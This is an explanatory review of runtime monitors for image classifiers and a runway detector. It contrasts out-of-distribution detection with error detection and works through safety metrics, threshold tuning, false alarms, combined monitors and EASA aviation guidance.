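Researchers have tested activation monitors against two targets. Henzinger and colleagues measured how often their boxes rejected unknown classes, while Cheng and colleagues measured how often their on/off patterns rejected wrong predictions. Both methods compare new activations with a record of the training data, so either could have been tested on either target. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged only on catching wrong predictions, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a poor proxy for detecting errors.

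### The argument for counting errors

Their argument has four premises:

1. A monitor exists to stop wrong predictions before they affect the rest of the system.
2. A model can be right on an unfamiliar input, and rejecting that prediction makes the system less available.
3. A model can be wrong on a familiar input, and accepting that prediction makes the system less safe.
4. Nobody can say exactly where the in-distribution domain ends, but anyone with a labelled image can check whether the prediction is wrong.

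They conclude that evaluators should judge monitors by out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, meaning the detection of inputs on which the monitored model is wrong. Evaluators can identify these errors directly by running the model on labelled data and comparing its answers with the labels, so they don't need to use unfamiliar inputs as a proxy.

The claim that a monitor's purpose is to catch model errors is the easiest to dispute, because it excludes threats such as model extraction, in which every answer may be correct. But it is hard to deny for a perception system whose only danger is a wrong answer.

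Li and colleagues object that OOD scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, but Guérin and colleagues' argument would apply even to a score that measured this perfectly.

### One set of images, two targets

Suppose a road classifier receives 1,000 images: 800 clear images of known classes, 150 foggy images of known classes, and 50 images of animals outside those classes. Monitor A, a perfect OOD detector, rejects all the foggy and animal images and no others. Monitor B rejects predictions with low confidence.

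| Image and prediction | Number | Rejected by A | Rejected by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 750 | 0 | 30 |
| Clear, wrong | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Foggy, correct | 105 | 105 | 20 |
| Foggy, wrong | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Animal, always wrong | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **200** | **161** |

Rejecting a foggy image that the model classified correctly is a success if the target is unfamiliar inputs and a false alarm if the target is errors. Ferreira and colleagues scored every alarm both ways in their 2021 benchmark, with the extra rule that rejecting a novel class is always right. Scored this way, the two monitors change places:

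| Target | A: recall | A: precision | B: recall | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unfamiliar images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 145 wrong predictions | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Monitor A misses all 50 errors on clear images, and more than half of its alarms are for correct predictions. Monitor B is better at catching errors overall, but it accepts 15 of the 50 animals. An engineer might still prefer A if mistaking an animal for a car were far more dangerous than the other errors. A count of errors doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

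### Where "in-distribution" ends

Guérin and colleagues show how unclear the boundary is by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10. Their network's accuracy fell as follows:

| Brightness factor | 1 (unaltered) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.937 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.379 |

These figures don't show where the images stop being in-distribution. At factor 2, four in five predictions are right, but evaluators who label the images OOD penalise a monitor for accepting any of them. If they label the images in-distribution instead, they penalise it for rejecting the fifth that the network gets wrong. Results also vary by image, as the network recognised one cat even at factor 4 and misclassified one unbrightened image of a frog.

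Test images count as in-distribution only by convention. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that a new image is almost never a weighted average of the training images. On a strict reading, only the training images are clearly in-distribution. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) notes that new combinations of familiar features are strictly out-of-distribution, but that developers can hope a model will handle them well. For example, a detector trained on cyclists in daylight and cars at night should ideally recognise a cyclist at night.

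Novelty has a clearer definition because it depends on the list of classes, but that definition can fail when an image is badly corrupted. Guérin and colleagues ask whether an image of a dog at the highest brightness still counts as a dog. Human labeling doesn't solve the problem, since images that are hard for people may be easy for the network, and vice versa.

They offer one unambiguous definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the images at factor 2 are in-distribution and those at factor 3 are not. This definition could help detect a gradual loss of performance, but it applies only to sets of images and depends on the model.

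The ambiguity has led researchers to set up incompatible tests. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) found that detectors must reject every image with covariate shift in some papers and accept every one in others. They point out that rejecting all shifted images while accepting all familiar ones makes sense only if the classifier fails on every shifted image and never on a familiar one, and that accepting both makes sense only if it never fails on either. Since neither kind of classifier is realistic, they propose accepting an image if the deployed classifier gets it right and rejecting it otherwise.

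### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how much it matters in practice whether a monitor targets unfamiliar inputs or model errors. They trained monitors on three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each collection with nine out-of-distribution datasets, three each for novelty, covariate shift and adversarial attacks. They used two network designs, so the 27 pairings gave 54 test scenarios.

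They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the dataset labels to reject every OOD image and accept every familiar one. On the 18 novelty scenarios, its median recall of the model's errors was below 0.93, so it usually missed more than 7% of them. Recall was lower still on covariate shifts and attacks. Precision was always 1 on novelty, where every prediction on an OOD image is wrong, but much lower on the other two, because the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

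Given its CIFAR-10 accuracies, the network makes 630 errors on 10,000 unaltered images and 4,480 on 10,000 images at brightness factor 3. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects all the brightened images, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, a recall of 0.88, but also rejects 5,520 correct predictions.

The result therefore depends on the model's accuracy and on the mix of images. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, recall for the same network would be 0.94. If only one image in 100 were novel, recall would be 0.14, because most errors would be on familiar images. Benchmarks with large OOD datasets can therefore overstate how useful OOD detection is for catching errors where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

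Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: activation boxes, Mahalanobis distance, and softmax confidence and energy, each with and without ReAct, which caps high activations. Whether one monitor was significantly better than another often depended on whether the target was errors or OOD images. Activation boxes clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was clearest for errors. A developer who relied on the OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

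### Leaving out misclassified training images

The choice of target also affects which training images developers should use to build a monitor. All of them belong in the record if the monitor is meant to recognise the training distribution, but images that the model misclassifies are bad examples of safe inputs if it is meant to catch errors. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Even a few such images can matter for activation boxes, because a single extreme value enlarges a box.

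Guérin and colleagues built a simple version of the box monitor with and without the misclassified images. Leaving them out raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although a statistical test found a slight decline. The improvement is small but takes almost no extra work, since developers already have the labels. Henzinger and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues had already left misclassified images out of their monitors, but they did not measure the effect separately.

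### Other tests of failure detection

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make much the same argument in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They complain that researchers present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether the method can recognise a different dataset. In such a test, a detector even scores better for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

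Their own benchmark measures the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. The table shows some of their results for vision transformers, a common network design, on CIFAR-100. In the rows for new classes, every accepted image of a new class counts as an error, and the test leaves out the model's errors on familiar images.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
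|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen kinds of a known broad class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat softmax confidence over the whole range of failures.

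They also found that earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence because of rounding. Many high confidences round to exactly 1 when stored as 32-bit numbers, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

More recent work also suggests that the best score depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified images on both older convolutional networks and vision transformers. For OOD images, the leading methods varied with the network and with how far the images were from the training data. Averly and Chao also found that the best method for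 novel classes was often not the best for errors on known classes.

### Reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs anyway

A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Suppose fog is so thick that a classifier can do no better than guess among three classes. It will be right on about 33 of 100 images, and no monitor can distinguish these from the other 67. Rejecting all 100 is sensible, but if the monitor is scored on catching model errors, the 33 correct answers count as false alarms. The other 67 count as errors caught, so the policy still scores well if missed errors are penalized heavily enough.

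Lucky results are more misleading in small tests. A model that is right 70% of the time in some rare condition has a 17% chance of getting five out of five test images right. An evaluator might then conclude that the model can handle the condition and that a monitor should accept its predictions there. An engineer who knows that the training data contained nothing similar has good reason to be more cautious.

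A related objection is that nobody can label errors in conditions that have not arisen yet. Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" for a similar reason. A familiarity check can reject inputs from the first sandstorm a car encounters, even if the developers never thought of sandstorms. A monitor trained on past errors has no examples of errors in sandstorms to draw on.

This is a good argument for building familiarity checks, but a weaker one for judging them by how well they detect OOD inputs. Testing OOD detection also requires choosing examples in advance, and those examples may omit sandstorms too. Labels are not always hard to obtain, either. Adding artificial fog to an image leaves its correct label unchanged, and every prediction on a novel class is wrong by definition. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images when testing how well monitors catch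 errors, but few papers on error detection include them.

An unfamiliar input may also need a different response from an ordinary error, because a closer look can resolve an ambiguous image but can't add a class the model lacks. A single suspicion score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) describes a rule that distinguishes out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from ambiguous ones. The classifier gives a probability to each known class and to an extra class for OOD inputs. If the extra class has the highest probability, the system rejects the input as OOD. Otherwise, it accepts the most likely known class if that class's probability is above a threshold, and if it isn't, the system rejects the input as ambiguous. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the probabilities are for pedestrian, cyclist, car and the extra class, in that order. The system rejects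 an input with probabilities of 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.70 as OOD, and one with 0.46, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.10 as ambiguous.

Knowing what caused an alarm does not determine how the system should respond. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated the response to an OOD input as a separate and mostly unexplored problem. It suggested asking a human as a natural approach, but warned that the system may not know what to ask or have time to wait for the answer. These difficulties arise after a rejection, so they are compatible with the view that monitors should reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones.

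### Keeping both kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues use separate monitors for unfamiliar inputs and model errors, each in its own layer of their runway system. In this compromise, they accept much of the argument in the paper by Guérin and colleagues, which three of them co-wrote. They score every layer, including the one for unfamiliar inputs, by the errors it catches, the errors it misses and the correct predictions it rejects.

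In the heaviest artificial fog, the layer caught 96% of the images that the model got wrong, compared with 27% for the layer that monitored the model. But it also rejected 94% of the images that the model got right. Dario and colleagues describe this as a precautionary principle and consider it acceptable because such conditions are rare.

The defence is convincing for the runway system because its specification excludes fog, which is reason enough to reject a foggy image however well the model performs. It would be much less convincing for a car that is supposed to drive in fog, because the monitor would reject nearly everything in conditions where the model was usually right. Separate layers also make it easier to choose a response, since an engineer can see which layer raised the alarm. But an alarm from the OOD layer shows only that the image's brightness or another simple property was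 unusual, not whether an unknown object is present.

A monitor can also use unfamiliarity as evidence of error within a single score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that feature scores designed for OOD detection are consistently worse than softmax confidence at predicting errors, and that much of the information in these scores is already in the confidence. For example, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved a feature score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 when it was combined with confidence.

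The useful part of the features lay outside the main directions of the training data. Shin and Kim's method measures how far this part is from the same part in correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines the distance with softmax confidence. They set all its parameters without shifted images. In 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, the method ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone did. The gains were largest on natural shifts and on networks whose confidence was a poor guide to errors, but some were tiny. For two versions of one network, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. The result still suggests that unfamiliarity contains some information about errors that confidence lacks.

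A system can instead use two scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proposed using one score to tell OOD inputs from familiar ones and another to detect misclassifications. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave each score its own threshold and accepted a prediction only if both scores passed. They tested this rule on mixtures of familiar and OOD images, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding the OOD score ViM to softmax confidence reduced the average error rate among accepted predictions from 36.8% to 32.1% when the OOD images were far from the known classes. When the OOD images were close to those classes, the rate fell only from 20.3% to 19.8%.

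These figures overstate how well the two-score system performs, because the evaluation picks the best pair of thresholds using the test data. Under that procedure, two scores can never do worse than either one alone, because the system can ignore the other. Li, Sha and colleagues also chose thresholds for softmax confidence and ReAct using CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, then tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD images. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall for accepting correct predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores together reached 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for ReAct alone. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9.

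## Thresholds, false alarms and combined monitors

The two-score system of Li, Sha and colleagues did worse when its thresholds were set using one kind of unfamiliar image and it was tested on another. Every deployed monitor has this problem, because developers must fix the threshold before they know which inputs will arrive.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues measure a monitor's effects on safety and availability with three numbers. If evaluators treat each of $n$ test inputs separately, the numbers are simple shares:

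$$SG = \frac{TP}{n}, \qquad RH = \frac{FN}{n}, \qquad AC = \frac{FP}{n}$$

Safety gain ($SG$) is the share of all predictions that are errors the monitor catches, and residual hazard ($RH$) is the share that are errors it misses. Availability cost ($AC$) is the share that are correct predictions it rejects. In the invented test of 1,000 images, the monitor caught 80 errors, missed 20 and rejected 90 correct predictions, so $SG$ is 0.08, $RH$ is 0.02 and $AC$ is 0.09.

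Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, so a safety gain of 0.08 is very good for a model that is wrong on 10% of inputs but poor for one that is wrong on 50%. Recall is $SG/(SG+RH)$ and precision is $SG/(SG+AC)$, so the three numbers contain the same information as the usual measures. Their advantage is that they share a unit, so an engineer can multiply each by the number of inputs per hour to get errors caught, errors missed and predictions lost per hour.

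The full definition weights errors differently. Guerin and colleagues ask evaluators to specify two "return functions", one for how a prediction affects future hazards and one for how it affects the mission. If missing a pedestrian counts as ten units of hazard and confusing a car with a truck counts as one, a monitor that catches one missed pedestrian has a larger safety gain than a monitor that catches nine car-truck confusions. Their experiments on classification, drone landing and driving show that such choices change how good a monitor appears. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three metrics to compare monitors for a car's perception system.

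Evaluators can also measure a monitor's effect on the whole system. According to Ferreira and colleagues, some researchers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions. This takes into account whether the system reacted safely to an alarm, which tests on separate images do not.

### False alarms when errors are rare

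Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of its inputs, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct predictions. Among 10,000 inputs there are 100 errors and 9,900 correct predictions. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. With an error rate $\pi$, a recall $r$ and a false positive rate $a$, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}$$

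At ten frames a second, 10,000 inputs take less than 17 minutes, so 495 false alarms is one every two seconds. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.9%.

A test set with many errors hides the problem. If half of the 10,000 inputs were errors, the same monitor would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. Benchmarks that mix familiar and novel images in equal numbers resemble this case.

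The monitor raises 495 false alarms and catches 90 errors, or 5.5 false alarms per error caught, so it is worth using if a missed error does, on average, more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if a false alarm makes a drone hover for a second and a missed error makes it land on a person, but harder if every alarm triggers emergency braking on a motorway. If the model errs on only 0.1% of inputs, the required ratio rises to about 55.

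### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Dang and colleagues tested how well developers can set a threshold when they do not know which threat the monitor will face. They combined three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), two network designs and four scores (softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and activation boxes), which gave 24 monitors. They tested how well each monitor detected the model's errors under nine threats: three sets of novel classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks.

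For each monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat under test
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The tuning procedure tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure. Dang and colleagues began with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it is a common choice. In 116 of the 864 runs (13%), the resulting threshold rejected every image in the test.

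They attribute this to unbalanced tuning sets. For example, suppose a tuning set contains 80 wrong predictions and 20 correct ones. A useful monitor that rejects 64 of the wrong predictions and 4 of the correct ones has an F1 of 0.86. Rejecting every prediction gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89, so a search for the highest F1 selects this option.

Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples from the smaller group until errors and correct predictions were roughly balanced, and then optimise F1. The other was to optimise the g-mean instead:

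$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0 and therefore a g-mean of 0, while the useful monitor has a g-mean of 0.80. Across the experiments, balanced F1 generally produced cautious monitors with higher recall, and g-mean produced monitors with fewer false alarms.

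Tuning with examples of the threat under test worked best. Adding the other eight threats made the result worse, and once those were in the tuning set, including the tested threat made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues conclude that developers who do not know the threat should tune on familiar images alone and optimise g-mean. They also compared optimising g-mean with the common convention of accepting 95% of correct predictions. The convention gave fewer false alarms but lower recall, F1 and g-mean.

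One of their examples shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It uses a Mahalanobis distance monitor to detect a one-step adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row because only the threshold changes.

| Tuning images | Measure optimised | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Familiar and tested threat | Balanced F1 | 91% | 32% |
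| Familiar and other threats | Balanced F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Familiar and tested threat | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Familiar and other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

With g-mean, tuning on the other threats set the threshold far too high. Those threats include many altered images that have suspicious scores but that the classifier still gets right, and the search raised the threshold to avoid rejecting them. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the tuning sets gave especially different results, so the typical difference is smaller. Their statistical tests compare ranks, so they can show that one tuning set is better than another but not by how much.

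The recommended method also doesn't account for how rare errors are in use. When its threshold is set with familiar images and g-mean, the monitor in the table rejects 32% of correct predictions. If the model were wrong on 1% of 10,000 inputs, the monitor would catch 91 errors and raise about 3,160 false alarms. Developers who can tolerate only a certain number of false alarms may do better to fix that number first. They can estimate false alarms from familiar images, but they won't know how many errors the monitor will catch when a new threat arrives.

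Dang and colleagues conclude that developers can't expect a monitor to perform as well against a threat they have never encountered as it does in many published results. Many researchers tune the monitor on half of their test data, which gives them examples of the threat they then test.

### One benchmark across five kinds of threat

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues avoided this advantage by setting every monitor's parameters using only familiar images. It tested three monitors on 79 datasets covering novel classes, adversarial inputs, distribution shifts, noise and severe sensor failures. The monitors were activation boxes, ODIN and one that reconstructs the input image, much as an autoencoder does.

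The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. The monitor in the invented test of 1,000 images has an MCC of 0.56. The table shows some of the benchmark's results for detecting unfamiliar images.

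| Familiar images | Threat | Reconstruction | Activation boxes | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Novelty: Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Novelty: German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German traffic signs | Adversarial attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German traffic signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
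| German traffic signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and found no statistically significant difference between the three. But the reconstruction monitor was very good at detecting snow on traffic signs and worse than chance at detecting fog on the same signs, which suggests the narrower conclusion that a result for one kind of bad weather is a poor guide to results for another.

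The monitors also made the system perform worse on ordinary images. On unaltered traffic signs, adding a monitor reduced the MCC from 0.96 for the classifier alone to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Monitoring took about 96% of the processing time, partly because the classifier was small.

Much of this failure probably comes from the thresholds rather than the scores. Ferreira and colleagues set ODIN's threshold at the lowest confidence it produced on the training data. In tests with altered images, the resulting monitor missed 81% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs but rejected at least 85% of familiar traffic-sign images. A better threshold might have made the score useful in both cases, but developers would have had trouble finding it without examples of the threat.

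Some of the published figures are also doubtful. For rotated CIFAR-10 images, the reconstruction monitor reportedly caught 71% of them with no false alarms and had an MCC of 0, a combination that is impossible if the test contained any familiar images.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Several monitors together might cover each other's weaknesses. Dario and colleagues tested this on runway detection with an ODD monitor that checks the aircraft's position and angles, an OOD monitor that checks four image properties, and an OMS monitor that uses activation boxes. The system rejects an image if any monitor raises an alarm.

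They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways. The test set contained 2,212 images, each showing one of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. This is stricter than the usual 50%, because an aircraft needs an accurate position. If the detector missed the runway or drew a box that matched nothing, the whole image counted as an error.

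The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, although its reported recall of 0.781 would imply at least 21.9%, so the published figures do not quite agree. The table gives the results for every combination of monitors, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. One is the share of images rejected, which is the safety gain plus the availability cost. The other is the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random, which is that share multiplied by the error rate of 0.202.

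| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share rejected | Safety gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.205 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.191 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.106 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.349 | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.277 | 0.056 |
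| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.273 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.408 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors but unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system and call the unnecessary rejections a major open problem.

Only the OMS monitor clearly beat random rejection. It rejected about 235 images, of which 88 were errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 47 errors. The ODD monitor caught about 102 errors, compared with 92 at random, and the OOD monitor caught 91, compared with 85. The differences for ODD and OOD are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

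### Whether the runway monitors are complementary

Dario and colleagues report that the safety gain from combining the monitors nearly matches the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. The published figures give this only limited support. The separate gains add up to 0.127, but the three monitors together gained 0.097, or 76% of the sum. The pairs came closer, at 85% to 88%.

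Some overlap is inevitable, so a fairer comparison is with three monitors that catch errors independently. With recalls of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.20, independent monitors would together miss $0.77 \times 0.80 \times 0.80$, or about 49%, of the errors, giving a safety gain of about 0.102. The actual gain is slightly lower, so the monitors did not visibly specialise in different errors. Three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch more errors together than any one of them alone.

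The drawback of adding monitors is clearer when the OMS monitor comes first. Among the images it accepted, 18.1% were errors. Adding the other two monitors rejected a further 30.2% of all images but lowered the error rate among accepted images only to 17.7%. Of the additional images rejected, 18.9% were errors, hardly more than in a random selection of the images OMS had accepted.

Requiring at least two alarms before rejecting an image would reduce false alarms, but it would not have helped here. Based on the overlaps implied by the table, this rule would have a safety gain of about 0.025 and an availability cost of about 0.058. The OMS monitor alone caught considerably more errors at nearly the same availability cost.

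These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor because it enforces a specification. They show only that the rule was poor at finding this detector's errors on these images.

### Results on corrupted images

The OOD monitor is more likely to prove useful on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions at three strengths to all 2,212 test images. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions do not affect it. The final column of this table is again the share rejected multiplied by the error rate.

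| Images | Error rate | Rejected by OOD monitor | Rejected by OMS monitor | OMS safety gain | OMS safety gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.202 | 19% | 11% | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Light Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 99.8% | 15% | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 100% | 13% | 0.047 | 0.108 |
| Heavy defocus blur | 0.616 | 100% | 28% | 0.130 | 0.175 |
| Heavy brightness | 0.605 | 100% | 30% | 0.204 | 0.183 |
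| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 95% | 17% | 0.080 | 0.050 |

Under light noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them. This made the residual hazard negligible but left the system almost unusable. Rejecting nearly all images is sensible under heavy noise, because the detector was wrong on more than 80% of them.

When all the images have the same corruption, the OOD monitor can't do much better than chance if it rejects everything. Its value comes from distinguishing bad conditions from good ones. In a stream with equal numbers of unaltered and heavily noisy images, it would reject 60% of the images and reach a safety gain of 0.43, compared with 0.30 for random rejection. If the noise were light, the gain would be 0.18, compared with 0.15 for random rejection. The monitor is therefore useful against corruptions that badly damage the detector,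 but mostly a nuisance against those the detector can tolerate.

The OMS monitor did worse than chance under Gaussian noise. At the heaviest noise level, 82% of all images were errors, but only 36% of the images the monitor rejected were. This is probably because the monitor examines the network's values for each runway the detector reports. When noise makes the detector miss the runway, the monitor may have nothing to examine and so accept the image.

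Dario and colleagues conclude that an OOD monitor should remove corrupted images before the OMS monitor checks the rest. The results for heavy noise support that order and also show that the OMS monitor would offer little protection against corruption that doesn't show in the image properties. Lightly frosted images are nearly such a case. The OOD monitor rejected about 20% of them, hardly more than the share of unaltered images it rejected. With both monitors running, the detector's errors on lightly frosted images fell only from 27.2% to 18.4% of the total.

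### What aviation guidance asks of monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning, but in March 2024 it published guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* identifies three targets for runtime monitoring in that guidance: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, the certification guidance requires operators to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution.

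The runway system covers much of this list. Its ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position but not the weather, its OOD monitor compares images with the training data, and its OMS monitor reads the network's internal values. The system has no separate check on the output, such as whether the predicted runway has a plausible shape.

Monitoring after deployment involves more than checking single predictions. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour. Three monitors that check one image at a time could not do all of this.

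In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the latest draft of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until August 12. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two arrangements for such systems. Either a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system replaces the human monitor. False alarms matter greatly in the first arrangement because a person who receives one every two seconds will soon stop responding.

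Concept papers are not binding. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and the agency had not yet answered the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

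EASA wants the evidence for a system to be proportionate to its risk and linked to its safety assessment, so the recall a monitor needs presumably depends on its job. For the most serious failures, the required recall could be extremely high. If a landing system's errors would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 flight hours, a monitor would have to catch 99.9999% of those errors to reduce the rate to once in a billion hours on its own. Designers would normally also rely on other sensors, backup systems and the crew.
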